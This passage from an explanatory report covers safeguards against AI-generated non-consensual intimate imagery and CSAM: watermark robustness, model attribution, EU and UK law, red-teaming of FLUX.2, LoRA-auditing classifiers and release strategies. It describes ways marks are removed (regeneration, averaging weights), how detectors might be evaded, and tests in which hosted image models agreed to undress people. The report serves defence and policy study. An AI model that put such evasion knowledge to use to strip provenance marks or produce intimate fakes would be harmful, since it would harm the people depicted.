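An image from the family has already come out of that autoencoder, so both passes change it by a similar amount and r is close to 1. An image from elsewhere changes much more on the first pass than on the second, so r is much larger.

To identify which model in the family made an image, the software adds noise to the image's latent and has each candidate backbone estimate that noise, using an automatically generated caption as the prompt. It then adjusts the errors, because some models generally have higher or lower errors than others. The model that made the image tends to have the smallest adjusted error.

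Across 24 open models in six families, the method identified the right model for 89.1% of images, compared with 26.5% for the best competing method. It wrongly assigned about 6% of images from outside the six families, including real photographs, to one of them. This error rate is acceptable for a lead in an investigation, but far too high for checking every upload to a website.

Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the method's accuracy on images from the Stable Diffusion 2 family from 96.4% to 9.2%. An added step that repairs compression damage brought it back to 75.4%. In small trials with the repair step, the method correctly attributed 92% of images sent through Telegram and 55% of those sent through WeChat. It also cannot recognize an unlisted variant of a known family and may attribute the image to one of the listed models. This is a serious gap because people who make NCII often use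 fine-tuned variants. Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

### Which marks survive

The table summarizes the tests. For the two GAN methods, "readable" means that the decoder got at least 75% of the bits right.

| Method | Cropping | JPEG compression | Regeneration | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked training images | Readable with 45% of the picture left | Readable down to quality 50 | Not tested | Survived rounding and noise; fine-tuning not tested |
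| Marked copy for each recipient | Readable with 22% left, after extra training | Readable down to quality 80 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stable Signature | 95% of bits with 10% left | 88% of bits at quality 50 | Removed without obvious damage if the attacker has the model's original autoencoder | Fine-tuning damaged images before it removed the mark |
| SynthID-Image | Designed to survive | Designed to survive | Removed similar marks | Does not apply, since the mark is outside the model |
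| Native attribution (DNA) | Not tested | 9% correct, or 75% with repair | Not tested | Cannot recognize unlisted variants |

Stable Signature has the best evidence of surviving fine-tuning, but its developers ran the test themselves and tried only one approach. Ordinary personalization changes the backbone, so it should leave a mark in the image decoder intact. Having the mark in only one component is a greater weakness, because people can generate images without it if a compatible unmarked decoder is public, as it is for the early Stable Diffusion models. A developer would therefore have to mark the decoder before its first release and never publish the unmarked version.

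Recipients can also work together to avoid being traced. Fernandez and colleagues found that when two people average the weights of their copies, the bits on which their signatures agree survive and the others become random. The averaged model may match neither signature well enough to identify either person. Special codes can help trace such groups, but the team did not test them.

### What tracing can prevent

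Marks are most useful against deceptive fakes, where the harm depends on people believing that an image is real. A website that checks uploads for marks can label a marked picture of an invented flood as AI-generated before it spreads. A missing mark doesn't show that an image is real, because the image may come from a model that doesn't add marks or may have lost its mark.

A mark can also help to attribute abuse. A hosted service could connect an image to the account that requested it, and investigators could use marks to link images from one source. Tracing an image to a person is much harder with an open-weight model. To give each recipient their own signature, the developer has to give everyone a different file and know who received it, but an ordinary public release gives everyone the same file. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes a successor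 to Stable Signature that avoids fine-tuning a decoder for each user, but the developer would still have to distribute separate files and know who received them. If a recipient shares their copy, the mark identifies that recipient instead of the person who made the image.

False marks could do harm too. Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone with access to the extractor could put another user's signature on an ordinary photograph. An innocent person might then be accused, or investigators might dismiss a photograph of real abuse as AI-generated. Developers therefore have reason to keep the extractor private, even though a private extractor does little to inform the public.

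Marking outputs does not prevent a model from generating NCII. The prospect of being traced may deter some users of a hosted service, but is unlikely to deter someone who downloaded a model anonymously and runs it at home.

### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

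*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban, which took effect on the same day in December, covers AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

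The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it generally commit to marking images, video and audio in two ways: with digitally signed metadata and with an invisible watermark. The code requires both because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. Signatories also agree to offer a way to check for their marks, which IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets as a service for the public. Signing is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance.

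The final code is weaker for open-weight developers than the first draft. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft of December 2025 suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training. In the final version, providers of finished AI systems have the duty to mark output. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code only encourages developers who publish a model on its own to build in marking. A company that turns an open model into an image app must therefore mark the app's output, even if the model's developer did nothing to help. People who run a model's published weights themselves can still produce unmarked images.

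Some open-weight developers have signed the code's section on marking anyway. The European Commission (2026) lists Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral among the signatories, along with Google and OpenAI. The list does not include Alibaba, whose Wan models account for much of the sexual video generation that Kamachee and colleagues found. Alibaba has marking duties whether or not it signs, but under the code's approach they apply to any system it offers in the EU, not to the weights alone.

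## Testing for harmful capability before release

Developers who filter the training data or erase a concept still have to test whether the model can produce the unwanted images. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model and count how often they succeed. Red teaming is fairly close to what an attacker can do with a hosted model, but people who download an open-weight model can also change its weights.

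### What a prompt test misses

A prompt test measures how often, on average, the testers' chosen prompts produce harmful output, but an attacker can find one prompt that works and keep using it. Suppose 10 of 3,800 test prompts produce a harmful image. Someone who picked prompts from that list at random would need 1,137 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If one of the ten works half the time, someone who knows which one it is needs only five. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Evaluation without Generation*: testing selected prompts doesn't show what a model could generate under conditions that nobody tried.

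The result also applies only to the weights tested. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can undo much of an erasure, so a developer of an open-weight model needs to fine-tune the model as its users will and then repeat the prompt test.

### The tests of FLUX.2

FLUX.2 is a family of five open-weight models from Black Forest Labs. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters and can both generate and edit images. The four smaller [klein] models have 4 to 9 billion and run faster on personal computers. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes safeguards at four stages:

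- **Before training**, the company filtered out nudity, pornography and known CSAM, the last with help from the Internet Watch Foundation.
- **After pre-training**, it fine-tuned the models several times to suppress NCII and CSAM, whether a user starts from text or from a photograph.
- **At release**, it provides filters for harmful content, and the licenses for its most capable open models require people to use them.
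- **After release**, it looks for misuse, sends takedown requests and may ban users.

Only the first two stages change the weights, so someone who runs the model at home can ignore the rest.

The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models before release. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in development. It used roughly 3,800 prompts for generating and editing images. Some were direct requests for NCII or CSAM, while others were disguised requests or attempts to build a forbidden image from permitted parts.

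People labelled the results. For potential NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For potential CSAM, they considered age, nudity anywhere in the image, and other sexual or abusive features. They also noted how a model avoided a request, such as by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image. These notes helped the company adjust its fine-tuning.

Black Forest Labs reports that its five models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Its post-training safeguards reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.

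The comparison with other companies' models is weaker evidence than the comparison between checkpoints. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings to improve its models during development, which its competitors could not do. The company does not say whether the final round used new prompts. Some models could only generate or only edit images, so they faced just one of the two types of attack.

The company reports violation rates relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, which makes the remaining risk hard to judge. A tenfold reduction could be a fall from 50% to 5%, which would raise the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one violation from 5 to 59. It could also be a fall from 5% to 0.5%, which would raise the number from 59 to 598.

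The [klein] models had the fewest violations. This is encouraging because the company expects them to be the models people run most widely on their own computers. Their small size may explain part of the result, since a less capable model can fail at a harmful request for the same reasons it fails at a difficult harmless one.

After the tests, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models under a non-commercial license, and the two 4-billion-parameter models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. This account of the tests comes from the company, which paid for them and acknowledges that they could not measure resistance to fine-tuning. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder than with other models, but offers no measurements to support this.

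That gap matters because people often fine-tune FLUX models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 63,288 image-generation LoRAs from one large hosting platform. Of the LoRAs with an identifiable base model, 68.7% used one from the FLUX family.

### Older open models and moderation tools

Black Forest Labs also reports that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the remaining violations when a company runs FLUX.2 as a service, but gives no figures. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation tools on images from five older open models.

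The team used a language model to rewrite news captions as requests for harmful images, and turned off any filters outside the image models. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images. The table shows how often each model produced the requested type of harm, including mild cases. Users made AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), respectively.

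| Requested content | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SDXL | AbsoluteReality | Juggernaut-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 66% | 36% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Gore | 94% | 98% | 74% | 84% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 60% | 58% | 22% | 4% | 28% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 70% | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| Stereotypes | 36% | 66% | 34% | 46% | 40% |

Each figure comes from about 50 images, so it could be off by as much as 14 percentage points in either direction. Even so, Juggernaut-XL produced gore so much more often than SDXL, the model it came from, that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing only SDXL would have missed this increase, even though SDXL's users could soon download Juggernaut-XL.

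Newer models were not consistently safer. SDXL is older than FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it had the lowest rate in four of the five categories. It also scored lowest on most automatic measures of quality, so it may have just been worse at following the prompts. FLUX.1-dev produced the most sexual content, and raters considered 30.9% of its harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The study did not include FLUX.2, so it cannot show how much Black Forest Labs has improved since.

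The moderation tools missed many of the harmful images. When OpenAI's tool flagged an image as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time, but it found only 30.4% of the sexual images. Amazon's Rekognition found 70.7%, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. Both found roughly two-thirds of the violent images and less than 7% of the hateful ones. Google's ShieldGemma did no better than chance on sexual content.

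These results do not refute Black Forest Labs' claim about moderation. The team used a fixed threshold for flagging images, and OpenAI's tool gave a sexual image a higher score than a non-sexual one about 92% of the time. A service could therefore catch more sexual images by lowering the threshold, though this would also cause more false alarms. It could also screen prompts and uploaded photographs.

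The results do show why the choice of judge matters in a safety test. OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% of all the images AbsoluteReality made from sexual prompts and 10.4% of those FLUX.1-dev made. The human raters found sexual content more often in FLUX.1-dev's images. A developer who relied on the tool would have thought FLUX.1-dev much safer, so Black Forest Labs' use of human labellers was a strength of its evaluation.

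### When generating the output is illegal

Testing whether a model can generate CSAM can itself be illegal. In the United States, generating it is illegal regardless of intent, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that British developers could not test for it either, because creating or possessing the images is a crime. Black Forest Labs had people label outputs as potential CSAM, but it does not explain how the testing complied with such laws.

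Developers can instead test the component abilities separately. If a model can draw both children and adult sexual content, the developer should assume that it can combine them. Stability AI prompts models for adult nudity and sexual activity to gauge whether they could produce CSAM. It reported that it tested all its models this way in the year to April 2025 and found no CSAM-related problems.

That result is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a problem. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large that year, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues found sexual content in 36% of the images the model made from sexual prompts. Some of those images were only mildly sexual, and the company may have used a stricter definition.

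Stability AI also worked with a British police unit to test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and the tests produced no CSAM. This result is more reassuring if the testers made many attempts. If they made 100 attempts and all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate an offender would need about 99 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

Component tests are most useful when the developer has tried to remove one of the two abilities. If the model still has both, the tests reveal a danger but not how easily the model combines them. Harmless substitutes, such as the child wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used, can give only a rough idea of how easily it does so.

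### Auditing a LoRA without generating images

Suriyakumar and colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed Gaussian probing, a method that tests whether a LoRA was trained on a particular kind of harmful material. The test doesn't require looking at the model's output.

The software adds the LoRA to its base model and supplies random noise without a prompt. As the backbone removes the noise, the software records the activity in one or more of its internal layers. It never turns the result into a picture. With m samples of noise and T denoising steps, the LoRA's signature is the average

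Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ),

where Δ is the LoRA's change to the weights, νⱼ is one sample of noise and Hₜ is the recorded activity at step t. A simple classifier then learns to separate the signatures of harmful LoRAs from those of harmless ones.

The team could have given the classifier the LoRA's weights directly, but the weights also reflect how the LoRA was trained. In a collection from Civitai, LoRAs for adult content tended to have larger weight updates than others, so a classifier could use size as a shortcut. When the team rescaled all the updates to the same size, the weight-based classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

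In the main test, authorized organizations gave the researchers access to LoRAs made for CSAM, but the researchers did not possess the LoRAs or handle any abuse images. Gaussian probing identified all 18 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Because the samples were small, the method could still miss up to about 15%, 8% and 4% of such LoRAs, respectively. It could miss more if offenders' future LoRAs differ from those tested.

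The 100% accuracy that the press release reports for this result leaves out false alarms. The method wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged 1.90% of the adult LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev, though Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these were trained on CSAM. The method may have been less accurate for FLUX.1-dev because computing and security constraints limited the team to four noise samples, compared with 512 for the other models.

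If a platform received 100,000 ordinary LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev and 100 made to generate CSAM, then at these rates the method would flag all 100 along with 4,210 ordinary ones. About one flag in 43 would be correct. The platform could not lawfully check the flagged LoRAs by generating images, so it would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history, before it accused anyone.

A major limitation for developers is that the method does not assess a base model before release. It detects only whether someone trained a LoRA directly on the harmful material. It was not designed to detect the danger when a user combines two individually harmless LoRAs or merges several models. The team tried only one way of evading detection, rescaling the weights, and calls for tests of others.

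### Reading the weights alone

Africa and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, avoid running the model at all. Their method uses the direction of a LoRA's changes to the weights and ignores their size. In the simplest case, the change to one layer is

ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a determines which inputs trigger the change, w is what the LoRA then adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength. The software uses a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to recover the direction of w. If w is (3, 4), the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and doubling γ leaves it the same. The software joins the directions from several layers into one signature and gives it to a simple classifier.

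The team trained this classifier without illegal material. They made 300 LoRAs from synthetic faces of adults, youths and children and tested whether the signature revealed the age group. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.993 and Gaussian probing scored 0.967. Gaussian probing did slightly better on a broader test with seven subjects, and combining the two methods worked best.

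The age detector did not confidently misclassify any of 627 LoRAs for unrelated subjects. It also worked when a LoRA produced a particular age group only in response to a trigger word, although its overall score fell to 0.83; its score for children was 0.96. The detector could help platforms find LoRAs with misleading descriptions, since only 21% of those in the survey came with detailed training records.

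A LoRA trained on both adults and children is harder to classify. The detector's estimated probability that a LoRA depicted children rose above 50% only when about 55% of the training images showed them, so someone who used mostly pictures of adults might go unnoticed. The team also found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details.

A more fundamental problem is that a screen that detects only children would also flag a parent's LoRA for a family storybook. A useful screen would have to detect sexual content as well, but Africa and colleagues have not tested their method on LoRAs that combine the two.

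### Authorized testing in the UK

The United Kingdom is creating a legal route for testing models directly. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that existing law prevented companies from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or put them at serious legal risk if they did. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorized testers, who it said could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page.

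The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations under which authorized people can test without committing an offence. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorization. The government can charge fees and set conditions, and it can make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by at most a fine. An authorized tester could measure how many attempts a model withstands instead of estimating the number from a harmless substitute.

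The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence targets people who optimize models for abuse, not AI developers whose models those people misuse. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks this offence as not yet in force. The law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act*, says other parts of the Act also depend on further regulations.

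Once in force, the offence could affect research such as Gaussian probing, which needs examples of illegal LoRAs to train and check its classifier. The Act has defences for the investigation of crime, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the power to authorize testing can also cover other organizations that need to possess these tools.

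## Choosing how to release a model

After testing a model, its developer must decide who can use it and in what form. This decision determines which safeguards keep working. A prompt filter works only while users have to go through the developer's service, and data filtering or erasure is much easier to undo once users can retrain the model. Developers can also release a limited version of a model or restrict how it is used. OpenAI, for instance, published only a small, filtered version of GLIDE, and Black Forest Labs put stricter license terms on its larger FLUX.2 models than on the smallest ones.

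### The options between private and public

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. A developer can release a finished program, trained weights, training data, source code or only a paper. It can do so immediately, after a fixed delay, in stages, or after some event, such as another group publishing the same technique. It can give access to everyone or only to applicants it approves. The paper appeared three years before Stable Diffusion, when people worried mainly about face swapping and voice cloning.

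How a model is released affects who can misuse it. Anyone can use a finished program, while weights and code mostly help people with some technical skill. Researchers could generate realistic faces more than a year before websites let people do it with one click, and people with no training could use such faces for fake accounts only after those websites appeared. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and its inventors had kept their code private.

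*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022. The table adds what each level means for safeguards.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Safeguards the developer can enforce | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | All | Nothing to withdraw |
| Staged | Limited versions first, fuller access later | Those of the current stage | Until the weights are out |
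| Hosted | A website or app | Account checks, filters on prompts and outputs, monitoring, bans | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on the number of requests | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Only those built into the weights, and only until someone removes them | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | The same as for downloadable models | No |

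A developer can also restrict downloads to approved applicants. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, because a recipient can pass the files on.

The last column shows what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an access ratchet, meaning that developers can widen access later but generally cannot narrow it again. A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has reason to begin with limited access. Even with a hosted model, withdrawing access prevents only future misuse and does not affect images people have already made.

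Developers can use this asymmetry by releasing a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible misuse between releases. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that image and video developers could first offer a test version or a fine-tuning service, observe what people try to do with it, and correct the model before publishing any weights. This works only if the weights stay secure. Stability AI began by hosting Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

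### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as releases

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 differed in more than hosting. DALL-E 2 users had to register with a verified email address and state their intended use. OpenAI blocked celebrity names and explicit requests, had independent testers look for weaknesses, and updated the system as problems appeared. When it later opened an API, it limited how many images each customer could request.

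Stability AI's license, user agreement and removable filter did not give it comparable control over Stable Diffusion. At first, people who misused the model mostly made sexual images of celebrities, whom it could already depict from its training data. In September 2022, a month after the release, researchers published DreamBooth, a method for adapting a model to depict a specific person using only three to five pictures. Other tools let users replace part of an existing photograph. Volunteers then built simple interfaces and ready-made settings, and others turned these into "nudifier" apps that anyone could use.

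This sequence helps explain why the two models had different effects. Making NCII of a private individual usually requires personalizing the model or editing a photograph. People with Stable Diffusion's weights could add both abilities without needing permission, while DALL-E 2's users could do only what OpenAI's service allowed. Open weights therefore probably mattered more than the training data for this kind of abuse, though the sexual images in the data made it easier.

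The release of Stable Diffusion may also help explain DALL-E 2's good record. Four months after DALL-E 2 appeared, anyone who wanted to make sexual fakes could use Stable Diffusion for free, without an account or monitoring, so few people had reason to keep attacking OpenAI's safeguards.

### Explicit use of three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI changed the training data for its later models but kept releasing the weights publicly, which allows a comparison between generations. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the most popular site for sharing explicit model variants, for images and variants (including LoRAs and other fine-tuned versions) based on each generation.

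| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Adult content in the training data | Included | Filtered out | Not disclosed |
| Results of three searches for explicit images | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit variants for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

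Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the true number for Stable Diffusion 1.x is higher. The SDXL total suggests that all three searches reached the limit.

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer explicit variants than version 1.x, mostly because version 2.x was less popular in general. The ratios in the table imply that version 1.x had about 76,000 ordinary variants and version 2.x about 930, which is 81 times fewer. If filtering had affected only explicit use, the number of ordinary variants would have stayed about the same. Relative to ordinary use, explicit use fell by about 60%, which is still a large reduction but much smaller than the drop in raw counts.

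Filtering may have caused some of the unpopularity too. Users complained that version 2.0 could not make explicit content, which a sizable part of the community wanted. But users also complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which a filter for adult content should not affect much. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture and in the community's preferences may have contributed.

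The return of explicit use with SDXL is weaker evidence. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on adult content, but its technical report does not describe how it handled such content. The change in data is inferred partly from people's use of the model for explicit images, so that use can't also be independent evidence of the data's effect.

Some users fine-tuned version 2.x to restore what the filter had removed, producing 186 explicit variants. Most users didn't need to, because version 1.x was still available. The low count therefore shows that even a modest inconvenience can make people choose a more convenient model, not that the filter was hard to undo.

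### A few models behind most explicit video

Kamachee and colleagues started with the general-purpose open-weight video models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They included every model from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave ten model families in October 2025. The team examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no way to count results. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them explicit, plus Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's content.

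The table shows each family's share of the results. The first number in each cell is the family's share of ordinary material, and the second is its share of explicit material.

| Model family | Reddit search results | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | Not available |
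| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |
| The other six | 41% / 8% | 24% / 9% | Under 0.1% / under 0.1% |

Explicit use is concentrated in one or two model families. Two families account for 86% of the explicit results on Reddit, and one accounts for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues also conclude that people use all four families they name disproportionately for explicit content, but only Wan 2.x exceeds its ordinary share on every measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each do so on one of three measures, and Stable Video Diffusion does so on one of two.

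Wan leads in explicit videos on Civitai mostly because it is popular for videos of every kind. A capable model that runs on users' own computers will attract both filmmakers and abusers, so a developer who expects a model to be popular has more reason to build in safeguards.

These counts are indirect evidence about abuse because the team counted all explicit material. Searching for NCII specifically would have been unethical and possibly illegal. Some explicit videos show cartoon characters or invented people, although the team found no sign that these models were used mainly for cartoons. The Reddit results count posts that mention a model, and a short search term like "Wan" can match unrelated posts. The study covers only English-language sites, and the video data date from November 2025, so newer models may have replaced these since then.

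### What the video developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues then searched the ten developers' technical reports and licenses for evidence of attempts to prevent NCII. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only the developers of CogVideoX replied.

- **Data filtering:** Alibaba gave it one sentence, and CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some.
- **Safeguards added after training:** none of the ten mentioned any.
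- **Tests for explicit output:** the report on Nvidia's Cosmos described them, and CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had run some. No developer mentioned testing a model after fine-tuning.
- **Staged release:** none mentioned it.
- **License terms against NCII:** five had them.

The documents for LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 mentioned none of the five measures. License terms were the most common measure, although they are the hardest to enforce once a model is public.

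The survey found that developers disclose little about their precautions, but they may take some that they do not describe, or that they describe only in other languages, since the team read only English reports. Disclosure also did not predict explicit use in this small group. Alibaba reported filtering its data, yet its Wan model became the leading one for explicit video. Mochi 1's developer reported nothing, and people rarely used the model for explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues say that the lack of information kept them from directly analyzing how safeguards affect misuse.

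This limits one of the paper's main conclusions, that developers who publish capable video models without effective safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced. The history of Stable Diffusion supports the claim that such harm is foreseeable, because the same kind of abuse had already followed a similar release. It is still uncertain how much harm a particular safeguard would have prevented.

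### Grok and the limits of hosting

The same study included Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, for comparison. xAI had deliberately allowed it to make explicit videos, which is unusual for a leading hosted model. In November 2025 it accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussions in the Reddit sample, but its share of explicit discussions was only 0.58 times its share of ordinary ones. The ratio for Wan, the most popular open model, was 1.39, so by this measure Grok Imagine looked less prone to explicit use.

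A few weeks later, users began to undress people in photographs with Grok's new image-editing feature. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualized images in a single hour on January 8, 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million in 11 days, an average of about 11,400 an hour, which is more than the researcher counted in the supposed peak hour. The two figures were probably based on different definitions and samples, so the exact scale is uncertain, but both indicate mass misuse.

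xAI could have refused these requests, since every one passed through its own servers. A careless hosted service may even spread abuse faster than an open model, because it reaches millions of people who would never download one, and Grok's users could post the results directly on X.

Hosting made it possible to add restrictions after release. Kamachee and colleagues cite a January 2026 NBC News report that X had limited some of the images after a backlash, although Grok would still make them. Alibaba could not impose even a partial restriction on copies of Wan that people have already downloaded.

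### Platforms that distribute and run models

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from a distribution platform rather than directly from its developer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

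Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

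Hugging Face also runs models for its users. Its "Spaces" are small web apps, often free, that let visitors try a model in a browser. A Space turns an open-weight model back into a hosted one, so whoever runs the Space can again check requests and outputs. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined these apps in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

The researchers took the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video, which numbered nearly 500 according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, typically with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. The researchers also plainly asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

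Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded image. Of these requests, 95% targeted women. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognizable figures, though the researchers could not tell how many of the others showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

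The report classes 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 4.9% of all requests, as targeting a minor. A later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts the share at up to 4.5%. The small difference does not affect the conclusion that some visitors sought CSAM.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because they did not advertise theirs as explicit. But it may be too high, because one frustrated person could have reworded the same request many times. The researchers could not check this because, to protect visitors' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses. The figure is also a poor estimate for image editing in general, because mainstream services such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse these requests (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*), and people they turn away may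 look for a Space instead.

The code review covered checks written into each Space, so it could have missed protection elsewhere, such as in an outside service that the Space calls. But seven models complied, which suggests that such protection was often absent or weak.

Automatic screening seems feasible. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that the group tried out a prototype in August 2026 that tests whether a Space can produce NCII. Such a test must check both for nudity and for whether the person in the uploaded picture is still recognizable in the output, because people can make sexual images legitimately. The model page for Hugging Face's *ncii-light-guard-v01* describes a small classifier that scores image-editing requests before the image-editing model acts on them.

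*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that, within days, France's high commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. Moderating stored models is a broader problem than moderating Spaces. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker was concerned mainly with cyberattacks.

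### Whether safeguards matter once an unsafe model is public

A developer might reasonably ask why it should weaken its own model when abusers can use Wan or Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Ovadya and Whittlestone described a similar dispute in 2019. Some researchers thought restrictions were futile if the incentives to build a technology were strong, while others thought even a delay was useful because it gave people time to prepare defenses.

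Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles change what large numbers of people do. Their main example is online piracy, and they cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who may be especially likely to give up.

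Piracy is an imperfect comparison because obstacles to it work partly by leading people to buy films legally, and a sexual fake of a classmate has no legal substitute. Many such fakes may be impulsive, though, and an hour's delay could prevent them. No study cited here has measured how many people give up.

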